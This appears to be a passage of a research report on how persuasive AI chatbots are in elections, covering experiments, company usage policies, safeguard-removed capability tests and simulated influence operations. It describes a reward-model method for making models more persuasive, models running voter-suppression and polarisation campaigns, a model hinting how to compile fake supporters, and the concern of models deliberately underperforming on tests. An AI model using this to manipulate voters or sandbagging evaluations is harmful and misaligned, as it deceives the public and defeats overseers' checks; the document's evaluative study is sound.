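None of these experiments with persuasive language models measured whether or how participants voted. In the United States, public records show whether someone voted, but the ballot is secret, so researchers have to rely on surveys or local results to learn which candidate a conversation helped.

Ash and colleagues went further than most researchers by contacting their participants again after the November 2024 election. They found no clear effect of their informational chatbot on whether people said they had voted, or on how they said they had voted on the ballot measures. The estimates of the effect on how people voted were imprecise, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The comparison group also had the official guide, so the study couldn't show how the chatbot compared with no information.

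An older field experiment, *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?* (Mann, 2020), did find an effect on turnout. It tested Resistbot, a political chatbot that predates ChatGPT. A message that reminded users to vote and gave the locations and opening hours of polling places raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points in a 2019 election. Resistbot's own 2018 experiments found smaller increases.

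That is about seven times the effect of the mass text reminders sent before the 2018 midterms, but Resistbot's users had already chosen to use a political chatbot. The message also asked them to vote without trying to change which side they supported. The result therefore fits the petition evidence that people who already care are the easiest to move to action, but it does not show whether a chatbot can win a vote from someone who began on the other side.

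## What company bans on political persuasion do and do not show

Nobody yet knows how many votes a persuasive chatbot can win. OpenAI forbids customers to use its products for political campaigning or lobbying. The ban may reduce the risk from models that do well in persuasion experiments, if it keeps campaigns and lobbyists from using them, but it does not by itself show that the risk is small.

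That conclusion holds only if people obey the rule or the company stops those who don't, and if people can't find an equally persuasive model elsewhere. The ban alone doesn't show that either condition is met, or how persuasive the model is.

### Permission, propensity and capability

A model's capability is what it can do, its propensity is what it tends to do when asked, and its permission is what its maker's rules allow. Any of the three can change without the others changing.

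Suppose a party wants a model to argue for its candidate in text conversations with voters, but the model's maker forbids this use. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the model refuses one such request in ten and shifts opinions by 5 points in experiments. If the maker lifts the ban, permission changes, but the model still refuses one request in ten and shifts opinions by 5 points. If the maker instead trains the model to refuse nine requests in ten, propensity changes, but the arguments it writes when it agrees may be as persuasive as before. If a new model shifts opinions by 8 points under the same rule and with the same refusal rate, capability has grown.

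Developers use this distinction in their own tests. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its plan for handling its models' most dangerous capabilities, testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that the company's latest models refused nearly every task in a simulated influence operation, but two completed more than half the tasks once testers removed the safeguards.

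### What the rules allowed in late 2026

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". Demobilisation means discouraging people from voting.

OpenAI's elections statement sounds less strict than its formal ban. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), published in May and updated on 20 October, prohibits "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, but lets campaigns use the company's tools for work that people direct, such as planning, translation and everyday writing. Bernard (2026) pointed out this contrast in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*.

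OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines political campaigning as creating or distributing campaign messaging at scale. A candidate may use ChatGPT to draft a speech, talking points or a slogan that a person will deliver. A campaign may not use it to produce mass emails and texts, decide which voter should get which message, or run a public chatbot. Messages tailored to groups of voters break the rule even if a human checks each one before it goes out.

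So OpenAI restricts scale and automation more than persuasion itself. Its definition of campaigning also covers only candidates, parties and ballot measures. Most of the chatbots in the British experiments argued about government policies, which would not count as campaigning. Some such uses might count as lobbying, but the help page doesn't define lobbying.

Anthropic now bans deceptive political persuasion but not ordinary campaigning or lobbying. Its *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, prohibits fake personas and news outlets, hidden sponsorship of messages meant to sway the public or officials, mass automated messages to voters or officials that conceal their artificial origin, and false or misleading information about candidates, parties and policies. In April, Anthropic listed creating campaign content among the legitimate requests that its models should fulfil.

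A party could therefore apparently build a chatbot on Claude that argued for its candidate, as long as the chatbot disclosed that it was an AI and told the truth. The election experiments tested something close to this. But having to be truthful could limit the chatbot's effect, since Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that about 30% of the claims made by a maximally persuasive chatbot would be inaccurate.

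Bernard's June 2026 comparison found that other companies gave less detail. It covers their election policies and statements, so it may miss relevant general rules.

| Company | Date | Open campaigning | Deceptive campaigning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 November 2026 | Scaled messaging and lobbying banned, human-directed work allowed | Banned |
| Anthropic | 12 November 2026 | Allowed, but chatbots must disclose that they are AI | Banned |
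| Google | June 2026 | No specific rule for Gemini in its elections statement | Rules for search, advertising and YouTube, but no specific safeguards described for Gemini |
| Meta | June 2026 | No safeguards described for Meta AI or Llama | Llama's policy bans creating or promoting disinformation |
| xAI | June 2026 | No clear elections policy | No clear elections policy |

Bernard also cites a report in the San Francisco Standard that xAI's Grok readily endorses candidates. What companies permit doesn't match how persuasive their models are. In the American benchmark of frontier models, Claude models ranked first and Grok last, although Anthropic's election rules are much more detailed than xAI's.

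### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI once treated persuasion as a possible catastrophic risk. The first version of its Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as one of four categories, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and OpenAI graded models from "low" to "critical" in each. Its recent models had already reached "medium" for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that, under the old rules, OpenAI had said it wouldn't release a model rated above "medium".

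The second version, dated 15 April 2025, dropped the persuasion category. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it dropped persuasion because "Persuasion category risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion." It adds that many of the problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level", and mentions its work on labelling the origin of AI content.

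OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would replace the category with its Model Spec (a document describing how its models should behave), restrictions on campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The company also said it would keep studying how persuasive its models are.

Goldman and Kahn quote an unnamed AI safety researcher outside OpenAI who thought it reasonable to handle persuasion through terms of service. He said persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than helping someone with a chemical attack or a cyberattack. Persuasion can also do good. Goldman and Kahn mention research in which talking with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

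The critics thought OpenAI had relaxed its approach to persuasion risk at the wrong time. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake given how persuasive the models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, said it ignored the danger to children and to people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be "a troubling trend" if companies gave risks lower priority just as their systems came close to posing them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had not even included persuasion in its new research categories, which cover risks that may need tracking later.

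OpenAI's case is strongest on measurement. Its framework requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, and no current persuasion test does. Experiments can measure before release how far a model shifts opinions, but nobody can use that result to estimate how many votes the model would change, let alone how many deaths or how much economic damage it would cause.

OpenAI's case is weaker on whether the harm is new and whether it can be undone. The framework counts an outcome as new if existing tools couldn't achieve it at the same scale or cost, and cheap AI conversations with millions of voters might qualify. Shifts in opinion mostly fade, but if they change an election, the result stands for years. The definition of severe harm also excludes political damage unless it leads to mass casualties or enormous economic losses, so a covert operation could decide a national election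 and not count as severe harm. OpenAI can reasonably reserve this framework for physical and economic catastrophes, but that choice doesn't show that persuasion is harmless.

The change also removed a link between a model's persuasive ability and its release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported early evidence that a coming model might reach the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity, and said this had made work on safeguards more urgent. The 2025 framework has no persuasion threshold that could have the same effect.

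OpenAI's bans suggest that the company thinks its models might be persuasive enough to matter. In 2024 it banned applications for campaigning and lobbying "until we know more", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI knows its tech might get misused in major elections*. Its current help page says the limits are meant to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI.

### What a ban can achieve

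A ban works best on firms that want to stay on good terms with the AI company that imposes it. A vendor that sells campaign software needs reliable access to a model, and its clients don't want to lose the service in the last week of an election. In 2023 OpenAI stopped a firm from advertising ChatGPT for political use. Futurism's *This is what it took?* cites a report that this was the first known case of OpenAI policing how other firms advertised its technology.

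A ban on political persuasion also makes it easier to remove accounts, because the company only has to show that the customer broke its terms. Without a ban, it might have to show that a network of campaign messages was false or harmful. The Insider's *Anthropic запретила грубое общение с ИИ Claude* reports that Anthropic blocked four accounts belonging to staff and contractors of Russian state media, but only after they had used Claude to prepare news material.

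A model's refusals can help before a company closes an account. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (Bloomberg Government, February 2026) reported that ChatGPT had refused to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese prime minister.

An operator who loses an account to a ban also has to rebuild their work elsewhere or pay people to do it. How much this hinders them depends on how good the alternatives are. In the American benchmark's comparison of four models on immigration, a campaign that switched from the most persuasive model to the least persuasive would have lost only about a sixth of the effect. One company's ban may therefore move business to its competitors without preventing much persuasion.

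### Why bans have limited reach

Violations are hard to detect partly because they are rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 of 10 million conversations break a company's election rules. An automated filter that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of other conversations would flag 900 real violations and about 100,000 innocent conversations, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. The company could have people check the flags, which is expensive, or make the filter less sensitive and miss more violations.

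The same text can also be legitimate or deceptive depending on whose name is on it. A candidate can sign a paragraph praising a tax cut without breaking any rule, but publishing it under the name of an invented voter breaks Anthropic's rules. The company may see only the request for the paragraph.

Anthropic's tests suggest that safeguards work better on simple requests than on long exchanges. The company gave its models 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. In simulated conversations that imitated the step-by-step tactics of influence operations, the figures fell to 94% and 90%. Anthropic adds monitoring after release, so the failure rate in practice may be lower, but real operators may try tactics the simulations didn't include.

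Open-weight models are a bigger gap. Meta's policy prohibits using Llama for disinformation, but anyone can run a downloaded copy on their own computers, where Meta can't read the conversations or close an account. In the Canadian election experiment, chatbots built on DeepSeek and Llama, two open-weight families, were not significantly less persuasive than one built on GPT. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic enforced their rules perfectly, a campaign or covert operator could still use models like these.

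Companies can also change their rules, and Anthropic has changed its rules on political persuasion twice since 2024. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from June 2024, banned lobbying and the promotion of any candidate, party or issue. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) ended that broad ban from 15 September 2025, but still banned targeting individual voters. The company said the broad ban had been appropriate while the risks were unknown, but had got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. According to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*, the November 2026 version removed the blanket ban on personalised targeting, but still prohibits deceptive targeting and misuse of personal data.

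Each change gave honest campaigns more freedom, and the latest version also spells out the rules against deception in more detail. There are good arguments for allowing more, since a ban on all advocacy also stops a small charity from drafting a letter to its legislator. But Claude's ability to persuade did not change when the rules did on 15 September 2025, so anyone who had inferred that ability from the old ban would have had to revise their estimate for no technical reason.

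OpenAI's changelog lists 14 revisions of its usage rules since February 2021. For years, the company has interpreted its ban on campaigning more narrowly than the ban is worded. A post on its user forum, *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, quotes Kim Malfacini, who helped write the rules, telling the New York Times that campaigns could use the tools and that the company wanted to prevent "scaled use". OpenAI revised its rules after the newspaper contacted it. Its current ban on political advertisements in ChatGPT applies only to "this cycle".

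OpenAI may also grant approved partners case-by-case exceptions to some restrictions, and Anthropic may tailor its restrictions in contracts with governments. Neither company says it has made such an exception for political persuasion.

Finally, a usage policy binds customers, but the company can still use everything the model can do. Its managers could use the model for their own lobbying, or a government could press them to favour one side in the model's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they train their models to treat political views fairly, and Anthropic scored Opus 4.7 at 95% and Sonnet 4.6 at 96% on a test of even-handedness. These scores are evidence of how the models behave now, but they don't show how the same models would behave if the company trained or instructed them differently.

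### How American consultants use AI

Bans haven't kept AI out of professional politics. The American Association of Political Consultants surveyed 213 of its members in March 2026 and found that 57% used AI for work every day, up from 34% a year earlier (*Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting*, 2026). Daily use was more common among Republicans (64%) than Democrats (49%).

ChatGPT was the most popular tool, used by 74% of the consultants, even though OpenAI has the strictest formal ban of the five companies in the table. Gemini was second at 51%. Claude's share rose from 10% to 42% in a year when Anthropic began allowing ordinary campaign content. The new rules may have helped, but Gemini's share also rose by 23 points, so much of Claude's growth probably had other causes.

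None of this shows that consultants broke the rules. They most often said AI had helped them draft proposals, presentations and internal material, which OpenAI allows. Only about a fifth to a quarter mentioned writing emails, texts or fundraising appeals, and some of these consultants may have used a model whose maker permits it. Only 11% described AI as a core part of the services they sold. The vendors whose chatbots texted voters in 2026 could also have built them without breaking any company's rules, because Anthropic permits chatbots that are disclosed as such and some models can be used without a company's approval.

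The survey does show that campaigns use AI models even when the companies that make them ban their use for campaigning. Even internal work, such as summarising polling or suggesting themes for a speech, can make a campaign more persuasive. Usage was also likely to grow, as just over half of the consultants expected to use AI significantly more in the 2026 midterms than in 2024.

Consultants' ethical views are closer to Anthropic's rules than to OpenAI's. About 80% thought it ethical to use machine learning to find the most persuasive digital advertisements, while 91% thought it unethical to present invented voter testimonials without disclosure. Fewer than one in 20 wanted technology companies to lead in setting standards for AI in campaigns. A ban on deception may therefore get more voluntary compliance than a ban on scale, at least from people who, unlike covert operators, care about their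 professional reputation.

### Why capability does not settle the risk either

The political harm from a persuasive model depends on who uses it and for what, how often it refuses, how quickly the company stops misuse and how many people the messages reach. A very persuasive model could do little damage if its maker enforced sensible rules and determined users had no good substitute.

Claude ranked first for persuasiveness in the American benchmark, but with safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task in Anthropic's influence operation test. A forecast based only on the ranking would therefore overstate the danger from those models. But operators, including the French agency behind a network of fake news sites, still used Claude for work that broke Anthropic's rules, so relying only on the rules would understate the danger. The network's small audience limited the harm,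 and that was unrelated to Claude's persuasiveness or Anthropic's policy.

Outsiders would need to know how many people tried to break a ban, how many succeeded and how much they produced before losing access to judge whether it works. The companies' public reports describe the cases they caught, so outsiders can't get the totals from them. Independent investigators could estimate some of these numbers by trying prohibited tasks with a company's permission and recording how many succeeded and how long detection took. The results would apply only to that company's products and that version of its rules.

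## How persuasive ability is measured with safeguards removed

Investigators have to remove a model's safeguards to learn what it could do for someone who got past them. Tests with the safeguards on measure how well the company enforces its rules, and their results can be very different. In spring 2026 Anthropic told its Mythos Preview model to run a simulated influence operation. The finished model refused from the start and completed almost nothing. A "helpful-only" version, which had less training to refuse harmful requests, met 59.5% of the success criteria in one scenario and 42.1% in another, according to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the company's results.

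Testing the helpful-only version gives a rough idea of how persuasive the model could be for an operator who has a stolen copy or has found a way around its refusals.

Refusals hide less of a model's persuasive ability when the task is open political argument. Mythos 5.1, a later model, refused only 2.1% of the prompts in a test of political even-handedness, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report on safety and capability tests published with the model. Some of those prompts asked it to convince the user of a position. A tester who asks a chatbot to argue for a tax cut will therefore usually get an argument, but it may be a weak one if the instructions were poor.

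In a good test, researchers give the model the strongest instructions available and measure whether people's opinions change relative to a control group. They also compare the model with something a campaign could use instead, such as an advertisement or a trained canvasser. Developers' own tests have often lacked at least one of these elements.

### Raters' impressions and real changes of opinion

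When OpenAI still tracked persuasion as a possible catastrophic risk, it rated its o1 model "medium" in that category. Chen and colleagues object that the rating rested mainly on how persuasive raters thought the model's messages were. They argue that OpenAI should have measured whether the messages changed anyone's mind, because research on political communication has found that perceived and actual persuasiveness are rarely correlated. The rating could therefore have been much too high or much too low.

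The political practitioners did barely better than chance at predicting which messages would work, which illustrates the problem with relying on impressions. But some impressions are more useful: in the petition experiments, the chatbot versions that people said they had learned most from also changed opinions most. Those people were describing their own conversations, whereas a rater judges how a message would affect somebody else.

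Anthropic's early persuasion test, from 2024, did measure opinions. People rated their support for a claim, such as that colleges shouldn't pay their athletes a salary, then read an argument by a human or an AI model and rated it again. Chen and colleagues consider this a better approach but found problems with how the test compared human and AI arguments. People who read human arguments were much more likely to have taken part more than once. Anthropic also compared human and AI arguments across different claims, so AI would have looked better if its claims happened to be easier to argue for.

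Chen and colleagues measured changes of opinion in their own experiments, but their instructions to the chatbot may have been weak. The instructions drew heavily on deep canvassing, which did poorly in the British experiments. The team also ran four pilot studies in which they judged from transcripts whether the chatbots seemed persuasive, which is close to the method they criticise. Their finding that chatbots only matched advertisements may therefore understate how persuasive the models could have been.

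### Training a model to persuade

Better instructions are the cheapest way to make a model more persuasive, but an operator with more money can also train the model. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two ways of training models on conversations from their earlier experiments.

In one method, researchers retrained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. In the other, they trained a separate version of GPT-4o, called a reward model, on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This method doesn't change the persuading model, so it also works with models whose parameters are secret.

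The team applied both methods to two open-weight Llama 3.1 models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 405 billion. Choosing replies with the reward model added 2.3 points to the average effect on opinion. Imitation added 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. For comparison, the team's estimates imply that training models like these with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.8 points.

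With the reward model, the smaller Llama's effect rose from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is thought to have taken about 50 times as much computing power to train. It was still less persuasive than the best model in the experiments, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which shifted opinions by 11.8 points. But models of the smaller Llama's size can run on a laptop, where no company can see their output.

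However, the small model relied on a reward model to choose its replies. That reward model was built on GPT-4o and trained through OpenAI's service, so OpenAI could in principle have noticed the work and stopped it. An operator who wanted to avoid OpenAI would need to build the reward model on an open-weight model, and the experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

The operator would also need tens of thousands of conversations, with participants' opinions measured before and after each one. Chen and colleagues spent $2.39 on each Prolific conversation, so 56,283 conversations would cost about $135,000. A political party or a government could afford this much more easily than a lone activist could. But only one group would have to pay, because it could then give the reward model to others.

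The gains were much smaller for models that commercial developers had finished training. Across GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, the reward model added 0.6 points on average, and in one of the two studies it added nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has fewer differences to pick from. They also think their method understates the possible gain, because the reward model could pick only among replies written under the same instructions. Letting it also switch strategies partway through a conversation, such as from storytelling to statistics, might have increased the gain.

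Training for persuasion with the reward model slightly reduced accuracy. The Llama models made about one more checkable claim per conversation, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. Training by imitation raised accuracy by 4.9 points, with no clear gain in persuasion.

### Why a default score is a floor

A chatbot's score with ordinary instructions shows the least it can do under the same conditions, apart from sampling error. Other instructions, a reward model or further training may make it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the average combination of model, instructions and training they tested shifted opinions by 9.4 points, and they estimated that the best would shift them by 15.9. A developer who tested only an average combination would therefore have measured an effect about two fifths smaller than the estimated best.

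The score is a lower bound on persuasive ability only in the setting of the test. A campaign that used the same chatbot on voters who weren't paid to talk to it could get a much smaller effect, even with better instructions. Some theories of communication also hold that people can be persuaded only so far, however good the persuader.

A model could also score too low because it deliberately underperforms. Removing refusals wouldn't necessarily fix that, because a model can accept a task and then do it badly on purpose. Anthropic looked for deliberate underperformance when it monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found none, but it found weak evidence that this model may be harder to monitor than earlier ones.

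### Running an influence operation unaided

Anthropic's simulated influence operation tests whether a model can run a campaign without step-by-step help from a person. The model gets imitations of several social media platforms and tools for creating accounts, posting and tracking the response. In one scenario, it has to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting by faking grassroots messages. In the other, it has to find divisions between groups in a country and inflame them.

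Anthropic announced the first results in April 2026. With safeguards, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks. Mythos Preview seems to have only just passed half, since its scores in the two scenarios average 50.8%. The older Opus 4.6 averaged 44%. Anthropic concluded that the newer models would still need substantial human direction. Mythos Preview was poor at managing networks of fake personas and coordinating their posts.

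By July, Anthropic had made the test harder. Models now had to find phone numbers and email addresses to open accounts. The operator could change the campaign's goal halfway through, and the largest operations lasted longer and involved more personas and platforms. The new scores run from 0 to 32, so they can't be compared with the percentages from April. Each figure below is the median of eight attempts at the hardest level.

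| Claude model without safeguards | Published | Voter suppression (out of 32) | Polarisation (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | July 2026 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Mythos 5 | July 2026 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model did better than Opus 5 on this test and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1, which came out three weeks earlier.

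Within about two months of the redesign, a model came close to the maximum score, so Anthropic had to decide whether Mythos 5.1 had reached the higher of its two thresholds for harmful manipulation. A model reaches the lower threshold, Tier 1, if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. To reach Tier 2, it must be able to run a deceptive operation from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and to build relationships, exploit people's trust and change their beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

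Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive. The test could no longer separate models near the top of the scale, and Claude played the people in the simulation. A simulated user can't show whether a real person would come to trust the model or still hold a new belief weeks later.

This is a reasonable reading of the persuasion part of the threshold, for which Anthropic has almost no evidence. The evidence on operations is much stronger. In July the company still thought Opus 5 would need a lot of human direction for many steps, and Mythos 5.1 scored well above Opus 5 in the voter suppression scenario. A cautious planner should probably assume that such a model can do most of the organising, and treat its effect on real people as unknown.

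A model could run a campaign competently and still change nothing, so a high score in the voter suppression scenario doesn't show that anyone would have stayed at home. In the American election experiment, Lin and colleagues told chatbots to discourage the other side's supporters from voting, and this had no detectable effect even on people who were paid to listen. The real operations that used Claude had the same problem, since most of their content found few readers.

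Near-autonomous operation would still save an operator a lot of labour, and a public product is already built on a model with that ability. That product, Claude Fable 5.1, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1 with extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Its normal training made it refuse both scenarios. But in longer simulated exchanges about elections, Mythos 5.1 responded appropriately only 90% of the time, about the same as Opus 5. In one case, a user kept asking for a list of invented supporters, and the model kept declining but described how to compile one. If ability rises while refusals stay about as reliable, each failure will give the user more help.

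### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework for catastrophic risks in April 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra precautions. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the new level concerns models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the version published in April 2026, lists manipulation as a misuse risk, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

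Google DeepMind (2026) has also published a method for testing manipulation on people. Researchers record each participant's attitude, then randomly assign the person to a baseline without AI, a model with explicit steering, or a model without it. Afterwards they measure the attitude again, give the person a chance to act on it, and explain the study. The method separates efficacy (whether manipulation works) from propensity (how often the model attempts it). A model that often attempts manipulation but does it badly needs a different remedy from one that rarely attempts it but usually succeeds.

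This design fills the main gap in Anthropic's simulation by using real people, who can change their minds and act. It also compares the results with a baseline without AI, though a model that beats this baseline might not beat a professional campaigner.

Deciding what result should count as reaching the threshold is harder, because the definition doesn't say how large a "substantial" change is. The answer could also depend on when researchers measure the change. In the contest with expert human persuaders, AI shifted opinions by about 13 points at first, but only 1.9 points remained five to ten months later. The initial shift looks substantial, but the remaining shift may not. Anthropic's thresholds have clearer numbers, but they measure how much of an operation a model can automate, not how far it can change a person's beliefs.

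### Exposure, competition and votes

Even a perfect measurement of persuasive ability would leave out most of what determines a campaign's total effect. Chen and colleagues complain that company and academic tests nearly always omit the cost of getting people to engage.

In the Wisconsin illustration, the chatbot's conversations won 500 votes. If the campaign could switch its chatbot from the average combination in the British experiments to the most persuasive one, and votes rose in proportion, it would win about 850 votes, which is fewer than it would win by doubling the reply rate.

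Tests of a single model can't show what happens when opponents have one too. Anthropic's simulation includes obstacles such as account bans and posting limits, but a rival campaign with an equally capable model would also be answering the same voters. If a small open-weight model can match a frontier one after some training, neither side is likely to keep a technical lead for long. The advantage might then go to whichever side already has more followers, better voter lists or more trusted messengers, which a model's score doesn't measure.

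Votes are the hardest outcome to measure in these experiments, for ethical as well as practical reasons. A company that tested a helpful-only model on voters without their knowledge would be running the kind of operation it wanted to assess, and the Zurich team's experiment on Reddit caused an outcry even though it didn't involve an election. Researchers can test unrestricted models on volunteers or simulated users, but direct evidence about votes will probably have to come from chatbots that campaigns use openly, with their safeguards on.
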